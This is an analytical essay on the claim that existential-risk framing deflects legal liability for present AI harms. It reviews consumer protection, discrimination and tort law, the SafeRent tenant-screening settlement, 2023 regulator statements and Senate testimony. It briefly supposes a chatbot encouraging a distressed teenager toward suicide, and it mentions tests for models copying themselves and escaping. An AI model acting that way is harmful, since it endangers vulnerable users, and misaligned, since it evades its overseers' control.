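# The argument that existential-risk framing deflects legal liability for present AI harms

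## The argument and the legal duties it concerns

The deflection argument is the claim that existential-risk framing reduces firms' legal exposure for harms their AI products cause now. This framing, used by people in the AI industry and by some researchers and officials around it, presents the main danger of AI as the possible extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity by future systems. Critics have made this argument since 2023, when executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

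The present harms are more familiar. For example, someone loses an apartment because of a computer score, or a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice. Firms that injure people have long owed duties under general law, though lawyers dispute how far those duties apply to AI.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Verge that industry figures "position accountability right out into the future". She was also suspicious of AI licensing, a popular remedy. She expected firms to meet the formal requirements, announce that they had a licence and carry on as before, without facing "any real liability when these systems go wrong".

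### Five claims and two versions

West's complaint packs several claims together, and they need different kinds of evidence. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The framing places the danger in future models. Open letters, speeches and testimony can settle this. It holds up if the speakers dwell on extinction and leave out today's products, and it weakens if the same people also ask for stricter liability now.

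2. The attention of lawmakers, the press and the public follows. Counts of news stories and hearings bear on this, as do experiments that show some people a message about extinction and then ask everyone what worries them. More talk of extinction is not enough to prove the claim. Concern about present harms has to fall, or at least grow more slowly than it would have, and it is quite possible for interest in both to rise together.

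3. The rules then written are tests and disclosures aimed at those models, often voluntary. Here the evidence is the text of bills and company pledges. Many concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which lawmakers usually define by training compute or cost. Where firms adopt the tests by choice and face no legal penalty for falling short, the result is a voluntary evaluation regime. A bill on catastrophic risk that lets injured people sue would count against the claim.

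4. These rules take the place of enforcing or strengthening existing duties. Good evidence would be a statute that gives firms protection from lawsuits in return for testing, a legislature that drops a liability bill to make room for a testing bill, or an agency that moves its investigators from one job to the other. Enforcement that carries on undisturbed while the talk of extinction is at its loudest would be evidence against.

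5. Firms therefore answer for less of the harm they cause now. Verdicts, settlements and penalties are the measure, set against what firms would otherwise have paid. A growing pile of successful lawsuits would undermine the claim, though not fatally, since the harm might be growing faster than the lawsuits.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that new rules displace old duties. A legislature can pass a law on frontier testing without changing consumer law, in which case the argument's earlier steps could all be true and firms' liability would still not fall. A fall in enforcement does not by itself prove displacement, because an election or a court ruling can cause the same fall regardless of anyone's views about extinction.

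The argument also has two versions, one about effect and one about intent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (Burrell, 2023) contains elements of both. Jenna Burrell, then director of research at the institute Data & Society, took from a 2010 book by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell the idea that technologists fixate on a future "just around the corner", and that this habit distracts from the present and absolves them of responsibility for it. This claim is about effect, so it can be true even if nobody plans the distraction and the technologists sincerely fear for humanity.

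Burrell also argued that a threat that has not yet arrived is impossible to disprove, and so has strategic value to people with money in AI. She pointed out that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the extinction statement soon after suggesting that European regulation, much of it about present-day concerns such as privacy and copyright, might drive his company out of Europe. She wrote only that the timing was "perhaps not a coincidence", and timing is weak evidence of intent because firms benefit from many things they did not design. Internal documents would be much better evidence, as would a record of a firm publicly asking for oversight of future systems while privately lobbying against liability for current ones.

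Proof that the signatories were sincere would refute the claim about intent but not the claim about effect. Conversely, a firm might try to distract regulators and fail.

### What firms already owe

Three bodies of law matter most here. They differ a good deal in who can sue and what a winner gets.

The main federal consumer protection provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (2025), which enforces the provision, considers a practice deceptive if it involves a material claim, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. It considers a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A company that advertises a chatbot as safe for children without any grounds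 risks a charge of deception, and one that sells a chatbot that seriously endangers children may face a charge of unfairness even if it advertises nothing.

The FTC explained the injury test in a 1980 letter to two senators. In one of its examples, a seller's servicemen took furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy. In another, a company gave away sample razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. The commissioners excluded "trivial or merely speculative harms" but included a significant risk of concrete harm. A forecast that some later model may end humanity would therefore, on its own, be hard to fit into the test, while a product on sale today that puts its users in real danger can fit before anyone is hurt.

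Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, so the FTC must enforce it, according to the legal reference text *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*. The agency can seek an order to stop from an administrative judge or an injunction from a federal court. To recover money for consumers after an administrative order, it must go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Civil penalties generally apply only if a firm breaks an administrative order or knowingly breaks one of the agency's specific trade rules, so a first breach of Section 5 can lead to little more than a promise to comply.

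Some of the orders still hurt the firms involved. In the 2023 *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, the heads of four federal agencies, noted that the FTC had made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. The statement plainly expresses the existing-law stance, the position that general laws already cover AI and contain no exemption for it. Its closing note made clear that it created no new rights. States also have consumer protection statutes, most of which let injured consumers sue.

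Discrimination law covers decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. A claimant can try to prove that an employer or landlord intentionally treated her worse because of her race, sex or another protected trait. Vendors seldom program software to reject Black applicants, so people who challenge automated decisions tend to argue disparate impact, which means unequal effects on a protected group and does not require proof of intent.

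In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the steps in a housing case about discriminatory effects. The claimant must show that a practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If the defendant does, the claimant can still win by showing that a different practice would serve that interest with less discriminatory effect.

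A rejected applicant can sue, and so can the government. Advocacy groups find it harder to sue. In the CoreLogic case, the judges held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no standing because an organisation cannot create an injury for itself by spending money to oppose a product. A successful housing claimant can win damages, a court order changing the practice, and legal fees. Remedies are narrower in employment law, where a worker who proves only disparate impact can get back pay and a court order but must prove intent to get punitive damages or compensation for distress.

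The three steps come from a regulation that the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued and has proposed to remove (Federal Register, 2026). Lehman (2026) explained in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that after a repeal, courts would decide disparate-impact claims without HUD's test. The Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and repealing the regulation would not undo that ruling. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), fourteen state attorneys general promised in September 2026 to keep enforcing civil rights protections.

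Negligence and product liability come mostly from state law and deal with injury in the everyday sense. In a negligence case, the claimant has to prove that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable firm would have, that this caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss the law recognises. Product liability focuses on the product rather than the firm's conduct. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design, or the lack of a necessary warning. The maker is liable for a manufacturing flaw even if it was careful. Many states require a claimant who alleges an unsafe design to identify a safer one that the maker could feasibly have used.

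In the case of the chatbot and the teenager, a negligence lawyer would ask whether a careful company would have tested long conversations with distressed minors before release. A product lawyer would look for a safer design, perhaps one that ends such conversations and directs the user to help, and would ask what the company told parents. The injured person can sue, or the family can if the person has died. They can win medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for suffering, plus punitive damages if the firm was reckless. Whether a chatbot counts as a "product" is one of the disputed points.

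### Liability after harm, rules before release

These duties mainly impose liability after harm. Someone who suffers a loss sues, and a court decides whether the firm must pay. A firm that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. No official has to know the right precaution in advance, which is an advantage with a technology that changes every few months. But the system depends on victims to notice the harm, trace it to a firm, find a lawyer and prove the connection, and on the firm having enough money to pay.

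A legislature or agency can require a test, a licence or a disclosure before release, and a firm that skips it breaks the law whether or not anyone gets hurt. Such rules suit the risk of extinction because no court would remain to hear a claim, and the damages from a disaster far short of extinction would already exceed any company's assets. Someone who fears extinction therefore has a sincere reason to care about testing. The same person may also want heavier liability for smaller accidents, because it pushes firms to be more careful while claimants can still collect damages.

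Societies often use both testing and liability. For example, drivers need a licence and still pay damages to the people they hit. The deflection argument therefore depends on a reason why testing would weaken or replace liability, and the law provides a few possible mechanisms. A legislature can pass a liability shield, which bars or limits lawsuits against firms that have taken stated steps. Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. A weaker mechanism is that a firm can cite the tests it passed as evidence that it took reasonable care.

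Tests can also worsen a firm's legal position. If an internal test reveals a hazard, someone the product later injures can use the result to show that the company knew. A company that publishes a safety promise and breaks it gives the FTC evidence for a deception case. A voluntary evaluation regime carries no penalty of its own, but the documents it produces can be used in court.

### A rejected tenant

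In the spring of 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment and received an email saying a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. Bedayn (2024), in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*, reported that she responded with references from two landlords showing she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. Louis ended up in a less desirable area, paying $200 more.

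The service was SafeRent Solutions' SafeRent Score. According to the complaint, it combined an applicant's credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and eviction record into a number between 200 and 800. Each landlord chose a minimum score but could not change the formula, and SafeRent did not tell landlords how much each factor counted. The formula also ignored housing vouchers, which are public subsidies paid directly to the landlord. Louis's voucher covered about 69% of her rent, so the score assessed her credit risk on rent that a public agency would mostly pay.

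What someone in her position can claim depends on what went wrong. If the report had listed a stranger's debts, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would be the natural place to start. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening report must tell her so and name the company that supplied it, according to the Justice Department's *Tenant Background Checks and Your Rights* (2024). She can get a free copy if she asks within 60 days, and she can dispute errors. If the screening company handles her file carelessly, she can sue for her losses. These rights don't help much when every entry is accurate and the problem is the formula, which was closer to Louis's complaint.

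Louis relied mainly on discrimination law. Her lawyers cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers, and argued that a score built largely on credit history would predictably result in more rejections of Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent answered that landlords made the decisions, and that the complaint contained no figures on who had been refused housing. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, the federal judge Angel Kelley (2023) let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. She declined to hold the missing figures against the tenants when SafeRent kept its data sources and weights secret. She ruled before any trial, deciding only whether the allegations made a plausible case.

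Louis also sued under a Massachusetts consumer protection statute that is similar to Section 5 but, unlike Section 5, can be enforced by private individuals. Kelley dismissed that claim because nothing in the complaint suggested the egregious conduct that the state's test for unfairness generally requires. Negligence and product liability claims would have been a poor fit, because courts usually reserve them for people with physical injuries or damaged property, and Louis lost money and a home she wanted.

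SafeRent settled without admitting fault. The total was $2.275 million, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, the case page of Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the tenants. The court gave final approval in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent must make its customers certify that an applicant has no housing voucher before they request a score, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). If SafeRent develops a new score, an outside party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it.

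Another tenant might well have lost. The Second Circuit ruled for the same company, under its former name CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, in a dispute over a criminal-records filter. The landlord in that case had chosen which records mattered and made the final decision, and after a full trial the judges found the link between the software and the refusal too indirect.

To test a general-purpose frontier model for weapons knowledge, an evaluator might ask it how to produce a pathogen and have experts mark the answers, or check whether novices plan the work better with the model than with a search engine. The result helps a developer or a government decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Such a test would not apply to the SafeRent Score, which was a formula for ranking renters. Even if a landlord had used a frontier model to rank the applicants, its refusal to discuss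 nerve agents would not show how it treats a voucher or an old medical debt. No test result would have entitled Louis to the apartment or to compensation.

A different test might have helped her. Before SafeRent sold the score, someone could have run it on past applicants, compared refusals by race and voucher status, and checked whether the people it rejected had failed to pay. The outside validation required by the settlement goes some way toward this, but it came only after a lawsuit. West's worry about box-ticking applies most strongly when the boxes cover a different danger from the one the customer faces.

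SafeRent tried to use HUD guidance as a defence to the claim under the Massachusetts consumer statute, which exempts conduct that a regulator has permitted. The guidance lets landlords consider credit history in some circumstances. Kelley accepted that it could support this defence, but noted that it had no bearing on the discrimination claims. To use the exemption, a firm must show that a regulator affirmatively permits the practice in dispute, and passing a weapons test would not show that a regulator permits a method of screening renters. Without a broad liability shield or a pre-emption clause, frontier testing could have weakened a claim like Louis's only indirectly, by using up the time of legislators, investigators and reporters. Louis filed her suit a year before the extinction statement, and Kelley let it proceed about two months after the statement.

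## What critics and regulators said in 2023

The complaint about distraction is several years older than the extinction statement. Kate Crawford, who co-founded the AI Now Institute a year later, made it in The New York Times in June 2016. She argued that worry about superintelligent machines distracted people from problems AI was already causing, such as biased policing software and adverts for well-paid jobs that Google showed to men more often than to women. The 2010 book by Dourish and Bell that Burrell drew on is older still, but it was about sensors and connected gadgets, not extinction. Crawford was worried about inequality. The idea that firms were also escaping legal liability became prominent in 2023.

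In spring 2023, federal regulators also discussed AI and the law, but they mostly made a different argument from the critics.

### The regulators

In early April 2023, FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya spoke to a conference of privacy professionals in Washington, about two weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI models. According to MediaPost's *FTC Commissioner Challenges 'Myth' That Artificial Intelligence Is Unregulated*, he attacked "a very powerful myth" that no law governs AI. He thought the myth appealed to people because they wonder how "dusty old laws" could apply to something so new and mysterious.

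Bedoya answered that there is "no AI carve out" in the law. He said Section 5 covers companies "making, selling or using AI" (quoted in Duball, 2023, *IAPP GPS 2023*). It therefore applies to the developer of a tool as well as to the bank or landlord that buys it. He also cited the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Fair Housing Act and the laws on liability for injuries.

He also addressed a defence that AI firms might try, that nobody can be responsible for a product nobody understands. He said the commission had "historically not responded well" to companies that called their product a black box, and had often acted against firms that failed to take reasonable measures against foreseeable risks. He urged companies whose software decides who is eligible for something important to think hard about whether they could explain it.

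Bedoya said the myth helps a "small subset of companies that are uninterested in compliance". He compared them to businesses that had insisted they were tech companies, not taxi or hotel companies, and so did not have to follow local rules. The comparison matters for the deflection argument because ride-hailing firms claimed to be outside the law on the grounds that they were new, without invoking existential risk.

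"I do not see the existential threats to our society that others do," he said, as quoted in Fox News' *AI’s ability to learn poses challenge to regulators, companies*. But he said that the models' unpredictability, combined with what their own developers were saying about them, added up to something consumer protection authorities had "never reckoned with". He did not accuse anyone of using fear of existential risk to escape the law.

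The closest Bedoya came to making this argument was a complaint about OpenAI. The company had declined to describe GPT-4's size, training data or methods in its technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety. Bedoya called this a mistake because outside researchers and officials need to test such models. An investigator or an injured customer might well want the missing details too. It is a small example, though, and OpenAI did not say that the safety concern was extinction. Global Data Review reported that Bedoya was still concentrating on the more common decision-making tools, not on generative AI.

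The joint statement of the four agencies followed on 25 April. Chopra and colleagues mostly pointed to things their agencies had already done:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders that the duties they owe to people they turn down apply whatever technology they use. A lender cannot excuse a violation by saying its model is too complex or too new.
- The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had filed a brief explaining that the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening algorithms. It filed the brief in Mary Louis's case against SafeRent.
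- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had published guidance on how disability law applies to hiring software.
- The FTC had sent Congress a report warning that AI tools can be inaccurate and biased. It had also told companies that they might break the law by making unsupported claims about AI or by releasing it before assessing the risks.

The statement describes a fairly thin record of enforcement. Most of it is guidance, and the Justice Department's brief supported a private citizens' lawsuit. Only the FTC could describe a specific penalty, its orders to destroy algorithms. According to the closing note, the statement had no "immediate and direct legal effect", so no firm could be penalized for ignoring it. The officials blamed unlawful discrimination on skewed data, opaque models and developers who misjudge how customers will use a product, and did not mention extinction.

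Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said in the FTC press release that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." O'Brien (2023), in *FTC Chair Lina Khan says she will ‘not hesitate to crack down’*, summarised the officials' position more cautiously, writing that many of the most harmful AI products "might already" break existing laws. The caution is right, because a law can apply to AI as it does to everything else and still not forbid a particular harm. Louis, for example, lost her consumer protection claim under a statute that contained no AI exemption.

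A week later, Khan (2023) wrote in *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How* that the new tools "are not exempt from existing rules". Her first worry was market power, because a handful of companies control the cloud services, computing power and data that start-ups need. She also feared that pricing software would help firms collude, that chatbots would help scammers write convincing messages, and that biased training data would shut people out of jobs and housing. She promised to look at both the scammers and the "upstream firms" that enable fraud, which could include a developer such as OpenAI.

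Khan's essay does not mention extinction. Her cautionary example was the internet of the mid-2000s, when services that people thought of as free turned out to rely on surveillance and a few companies became dominant. She attributed this to policy choices. If she was right, a young industry can avoid scrutiny without frightening anyone, while the public is delighted with it.

Some of the coverage made this unclear. Bove (2023), in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*, began with warnings that AI could "overpower its human creators" and then introduced market concentration as "a much more immediate risk". Bove drew this contrast himself, and readers could easily have concluded that Khan had dismissed the fear of extinction, when she had not discussed it.

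CIO Dive reported that, at a bookshop talk after the essay came out, Khan warned AI businesses that they were not operating in a regulatory vacuum. She also said that any federal privacy law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let states go further instead of broadly pre-empting their laws. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly* criticized the essay for making clear neither the regulatory problem nor the "here's how". The criticism has some merit, because Khan was promising to enforce the law, which is not evidence of enforcement. Agencies also have an interest in saying that their statutes cover a new industry, because they are claiming jurisdiction over it. The federal agencies' priorities changed after 2024.

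### The May hearing

On 16 May 2023, three witnesses testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur known for criticising the industry. None of them had lost a home or a job to an algorithm, or represented people who had. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the series of hearings that this one opened and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

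Altman asked for a licensing agency, according to the testimony and transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). In his written testimony, he suggested licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", with testing before release. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would make, Altman said he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the threshold could depend on computing power, but that he would prefer to define it by abilities such as manipulating people or helping to create new biological agents.

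The Verge highlighted an exchange in which Senator Mazie Hirono brought up a fake picture of Donald Trump being arrested. Altman said that generated images should carry a label, and Hirono pointed out that this didn't require a licensing scheme. He agreed, and said the scheme was not meant for "what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI smarter than humans across a wide range of tasks. He was therefore proposing a modest rule for current products and a licence for future ones. The critics were right that his main remedy would have done little about the products OpenAI was selling at the time.

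Altman was vaguer about liability. Senator Dick Durbin asked what Congress should learn from Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Altman said he didn't know the right answer yet. He said that companies like his "bear a lot of responsibility" but that users do too, and that a very new technology needs a new framework. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether someone harmed by the tool could sue. Altman started to say that this was beyond his legal expertise, then agreed that companies should have "clear responsibility" and told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection.

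Senator Josh Hawley suggested that, instead of creating an agency, Congress could simply give anyone harmed by generative AI a federal right to sue. Altman asked, "Can't people sue us?" He thought many other laws already allowed it, and said clearer consumer protection laws would "definitely" be a good thing.

Both men had a point. People could already sue under many laws, as Louis had, but not under Section 5. The executive whom critics most often accused of deflection told the Senate much the same thing as Bedoya and Khan, that existing law applied to his company. He did not ask for a liability shield or offer to accept stricter liability, and nothing he said would have stopped OpenAI's lawyers from contesting a claim.

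Montgomery put the existing-law stance more firmly than Altman. She said "AI is not a shield" and that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is responsible today, whether it relied on software or a person. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, she named the risk of not holding companies accountable for the harms "they're causing today". This is close to the critics' complaint, but her employer, IBM, had an interest in it. Her examples placed responsibility on the business that uses a tool, and IBM sells tools to businesses. She also supported making liability depend on whether a company took reasonable care.

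Marcus, the industry's critic on the panel, trusted existing law least. He told Hawley that it was written long before today's AI and left gaps, for instance over mass-produced misinformation. He also said lawsuits can take a decade or more. He wanted to keep litigation as one tool among several and add a cabinet-level agency. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit, such as a $100 billion suit against IBM, is powerful in itself.

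Most of the hearing transcript is not about extinction but about issues that were already current in 2023: elections, jobs, copyright, local news, privacy and children. The Verge nevertheless wrote that the industry's representatives often pointed to hypothetical future harms and gave "scant attention" to known problems, noting that AI surveillance never came up and facial recognition got only a passing mention. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs. He said that the technology could "go quite wrong" only after Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear.

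Towards the end of the hearing, Altman said they had spent most of the time on current risks, which he thought was appropriate, though he wanted future risks discussed too. Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". The hearing is therefore a poor example of extinction crowding out everything else. It better illustrates a narrower problem, since the main advocate of the remedy senators liked best intended it for models that did not exist yet.

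The transcript also shows how widespread the myth Bedoya described was. Graham listed the usual ways of protecting consumers from a product and called statutory schemes "nonexistent here", though four agencies had listed the statutes they enforce three weeks earlier. He compared AI to social media and nuclear power stations, and seems to have thought no law covered it because the technology was new. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, had a more practical worry that even if Congress created ten new agencies, companies would "run circles" around them unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

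### The critics

West made her complaint about accountability and licensing to The Verge that week, objecting particularly to talk of AGI. According to the AI Now Institute, she thought people should have been discussing faulty predictive policing, racially biased facial recognition and misinformation instead. Her model was the European Union's draft AI Act, which would have banned some current uses of AI outright. She wanted rules that covered products already in use, and because a ban applies before anyone gets hurt, she was not simply choosing lawsuits over regulation.

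Nothing in Altman's proposal would have protected a licensed firm from lawsuits. West was predicting how a licence would work in practice. That prediction is plausible mainly if a licence makes officials and reporters lose interest, or if courts give the licence a lot of weight.

In the same article, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, who both ran smaller AI companies, disliked licensing for a reason unrelated to liability. They thought it would entrench the largest companies. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who had lost her job at Google after writing about the harms of language models, was more sympathetic to licensing and could imagine licences for individual developers.

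That same month, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and Crawford's co-founder at AI Now, objected on moral grounds to comments by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to warn about AI. Hinton had told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher Google had forced out, were not as "existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. Whittaker told Fast Company that present harms fall hardest on people with the least power and can be existential for them. Her objection is about whose suffering counts, and it could be correct even if every AI firm paid for all the damage it caused.

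The extinction statement came out at the end of May, and Burrell published her essay a week later. She questioned the timing and argued that the signatories were directing attention to the power of the machine and away from the wealth and power its owners stood to gain. This might matter in court, where a claimant needs a human or corporate defendant and blaming the model is a convenient defense. Bedoya had already said that the FTC didn't accept that sort of defense. Burrell did not discuss lawsuits. She worried that the statement would drown out conversations on issues such as biased facial recognition, privacy and the treatment of workers who help build AI systems.

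Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the clearest accusation that the deflection is deliberate. Their essay *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* appeared in Scientific American online in August 2023 and in print the following February. They wrote that corporate labs produce pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and urged agencies not to "fall for this maneuver". They called the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made at the White House in the summer of 2023 "toothless". Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, also warned that year against relying on self-regulation.

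Hanna and Bender gave examples of such reports, including a Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. They did not name an agency that had dropped an investigation, or a legislator who had abandoned a bill, because of such a report. They also dismissed the risk of extinction, partly because they thought language models were like "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that could not reason. That view was contested in 2023 and is much harder to hold now. The deflection argument does not depend on it, because the risk of extinction could distract people just as much if it were real.

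That same month, AI Now and two allied groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, turned the complaint into a policy proposal called Zero Trust AI Governance. The groups wanted officials to begin by vigorously enforcing existing laws. This was their closest point of agreement with regulators, who also wanted to make more use of existing law. But the groups plainly did not think existing law was enough, since they also wanted simple, firm prohibitions and a requirement that companies prove their systems were not harmful.

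Janet Haven, who directed Data & Society, the institute where Burrell worked, made the argument to the Senate in December. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had invited her to a forum whose title included "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) granted that doomsday was "to be sure, a risk", but argued that no evidence justified making it lawmakers' main concern and that it "should not distract Congress" from harms such as biased medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about benefits. She wanted legislation on these harms first, based on the powers the government already had.

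Haven asked for accountability but never mentioned liability. The remedies she listed were testing, impact assessments, transparency, data protection and the option of not using a system at all. She thought these would help with future dangers too, citing researchers who had tested whether generative AI could help create poisons and bioweapons. This is in slight tension with her claim, for which she cited Burrell, that doomsday threats are "unprovable and unfalsifiable". Her own example shows that some of the steps that might lead to extinction can be tested, even though extinction itself cannot. Her statement also fits poorly with the broader version of the deflection argument, because she objected to starting with hypothetical harms but expected mandatory testing to strengthen the protection people have now.

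### Two different culprits

The regulators and the critics agreed that firms should answer for what their products do now, but they identified different obstacles. Bedoya and Khan saw the obstacle as the belief that no law covered AI, and they tried to correct it by listing the laws that applied. The critics thought talk of extinction was pulling attention and rule-making towards the future.

No regulator linked existential-risk framing to the avoidance of legal liability in the speeches and documents of April and May 2023. Bedoya came nearest. He discussed existential threats and who profits from the myth that AI is unregulated in the same speech, but he did not connect them. Khan and the joint statement did not mention extinction. Timing partly explains this, since the speeches and documents came after the pause letter but before the extinction statement. It would still be wrong to quote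 "no AI exemption" as official support for the critics' theory.

The regulators' position somewhat weakens the theory. If existing law already covers AI, frightening talk can at most persuade people that there is a legal vacuum, or tempt officials to neglect the laws they have. People can also come to believe in a vacuum without hearing about extinction. Altman told Durbin that a very new technology needed a new framework, and Graham saw no statutes at all. Both were responding to novelty, and a firm could exploit that belief equally well by promising benefits, such as a cure for cancer.

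The critics' argument about incentives was stronger. A company that sells chatbots would understandably rather discuss a licence for some later system than a lawsuit over the current one. But technology executives have long asked for regulation, as TIME pointed out after the hearing. Mark Zuckerberg and others had often done so, although Durbin said he could not recall companies pleading with senators to regulate them.

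Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. He had proposed something very similar in 2023. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus accused him of trying to block regulation "at every turn". The reversal is a reason to doubt how much Altman had wanted the licence, though Washington had turned against AI regulation in the meantime and he may simply have followed. It is also somewhat at odds with the idea that he was using safety tests to escape liability, since he would then presumably have wanted to keep the tests.

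The critics of 2023 showed that firms had a motive for emphasizing existential risk and that at least one prominent proposal was aimed at future models, but not that lawmakers or the public had lost interest in present harms, or that any firm had paid less as a result. West made a prediction, Burrell drew an inference from timing, and Haven argued about priorities. None of them compared how much attention present harms received before and after the extinction statement.

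## How far existing law reaches AI harms

Regulators said in 2023 that existing law covers AI. The deflection argument depends on the stronger claim that this law would cost AI firms a lot of money if officials and the public focused on present harms. If firms would rarely have to pay even then, there is little liability to deflect.

Lawyers disagree about how far existing law reaches AI harms. Some think judges can adapt general law to AI, as they have adapted it to earlier technologies. Others see gaps that only new statutes can fill. TechFreedom and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), two groups sceptical of regulation, think the FTC claims more power over AI than Section 5 of the FTC Act gives it.

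Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, comes closest to the first view in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tort law is the mostly judge-made set of rules that lets people sue over injuries. He thinks ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and that judges can develop it to cover most of what matters. But he considers liability alone inadequate and also wants regulation before release.

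### Whether a chatbot is a product

A user injured by a chatbot may be able to recover damages without proving negligence if the chatbot is legally a product, but she generally has to prove negligence if it is a service.

Product liability law developed around physical goods. In a 1991 case, two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia sued its publisher and lost, because a federal appeals court held that product liability does not extend to the ideas in a book. The judges distinguished pilots' navigation charts as technical tools, like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product too. A chatbot resembles both a book and a technical tool, because it is designed software that produces words. A claimant's lawyer will therefore prefer to base the case on a design flaw, such as missing age checks, rather than on a particular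 sentence the chatbot produced.

According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, although the first court to rule on AI models favoured "product". He is less enthusiastic about that classification than most tort scholars are. Product liability depends on a sale or other commercial distribution, so it would not cover injuries from stolen models, many open-source releases, or models that a company uses only internally.

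Contracts are another obstacle, because people who use software almost always agree to terms that disclaim liability. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the middle of the last century, but disclaimers for software still hold, according to the essay *How Should AI Liability Work*. However, a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so these terms don't bind a non-user whom a chatbot user attacks.

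### Fault, cause and the kind of loss

Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, and his parents sue the developer for negligence. They cannot point to a faulty line of code, because the model is an enormous array of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program.

Ramakrishnan thinks scholars worry too much about how hard it is to see inside an AI system. Courts decide whether an employer supervised a worker carelessly by looking at training and accident rates, without examining the worker's brain. With a chatbot, they can look at the company's tests and its decision to release the product. He expects parents suing over a chatbot in an extreme case to find enough evidence to reach a jury. But finding that evidence costs money, and the uncertainty lowers the settlement they can expect or may stop them from suing at all.

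He proposes letting the jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if that behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong for a human. Judges have long allowed a similar inference in accidents that rarely happen without negligence, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. Until they extend it to AI models, the parents bear the full burden of proving negligence.

Causation can be hard to prove. If the company skipped a round of safety tests, the parents have to show that those tests would have prevented the death, perhaps by delaying the release or adding a safeguard. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI and catastrophic risk, argues that this will often be impossible because the models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that judges relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants, as they did for workers with cancers from asbestos.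 When a company fails to warn of a danger, judges may also presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. He is right about the precedents, but judges do not have to follow them for AI, and a well-funded defendant can litigate the question for years.

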